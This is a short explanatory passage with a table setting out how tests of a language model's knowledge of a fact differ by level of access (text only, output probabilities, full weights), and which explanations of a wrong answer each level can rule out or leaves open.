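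None of these kinds of access can prove that a model never learned a fact, because a test that doesn't find the fact may have been too weak. Training records can show that a fact was absent from the data, though a model might still infer it from other facts. Each row of the table adds to the tests in the row above.

| Access | Possible tests | Explanations of a wrong answer that these can exclude | Explanations that remain |
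|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Repeated samples, other wordings, answer options, reasoning, the text that preceded the fact | An unlucky sample, a confusing question, a refusal, a failure that reasoning would fix | A good ranking hidden by a preference for one answer, a fact encoded but not expressed, a fact never learned |
| Output probabilities | Probability of each candidate answer, P(True), logit margins with a fitted threshold | A more probable answer that greedy decoding missed, a shifted threshold | A fact present only in the hidden states or parameters, a fact never learned |
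| Full weights | Probes with controls, removing or adding directions, further training on other facts | A fact that a linear probe can read, a fact that retraining would bring back | A fact stored in a form that no test recovered, a fact lost after training, a fact never learned |
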